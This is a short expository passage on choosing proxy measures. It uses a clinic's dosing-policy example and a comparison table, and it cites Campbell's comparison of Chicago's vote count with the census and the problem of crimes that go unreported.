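The objection is correct, but some proxies are weaker than others. They differ in cost, in how independent their errors are of the label's errors, and in how much they have been optimised against. A clinic that trains a dosing policy on monitor readings might compare its options as follows.

| Measure | Cost | Are its errors independent of the monitor's? | Exposure to optimisation |
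|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor itself | Low | No | High |
| A second sensor of the same type | Moderate | Only partly | Low at first |
| Patients' symptom diaries | Low | Largely | Low, unless used to choose policies |
| Hospital admissions for severe lows | Low, but events are rare | Largely | Low, unless the clinic has an admissions target |

The clinic needs a quick, inexpensive measure for training because the algorithm uses it constantly. An occasional audit can use a slower or more expensive one. The audit measure can even be less precise than the monitor and still be useful if it catches harms the monitor misses. Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote count and census supports the emphasis on a measure's exposure to distortion. Nobody had a reason to distort the census, and people trusted it more than the vote count even though it had fewer safeguards.

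Comparing several measures of a harm works only if at least one of them responds to the harm. Arrests, convictions and victims' complaints, for example, may all miss crimes that nobody reports. A court that wants to limit such crimes cannot learn how many there are by comparing those records, so it can only show how its conclusions would change under different assumptions.
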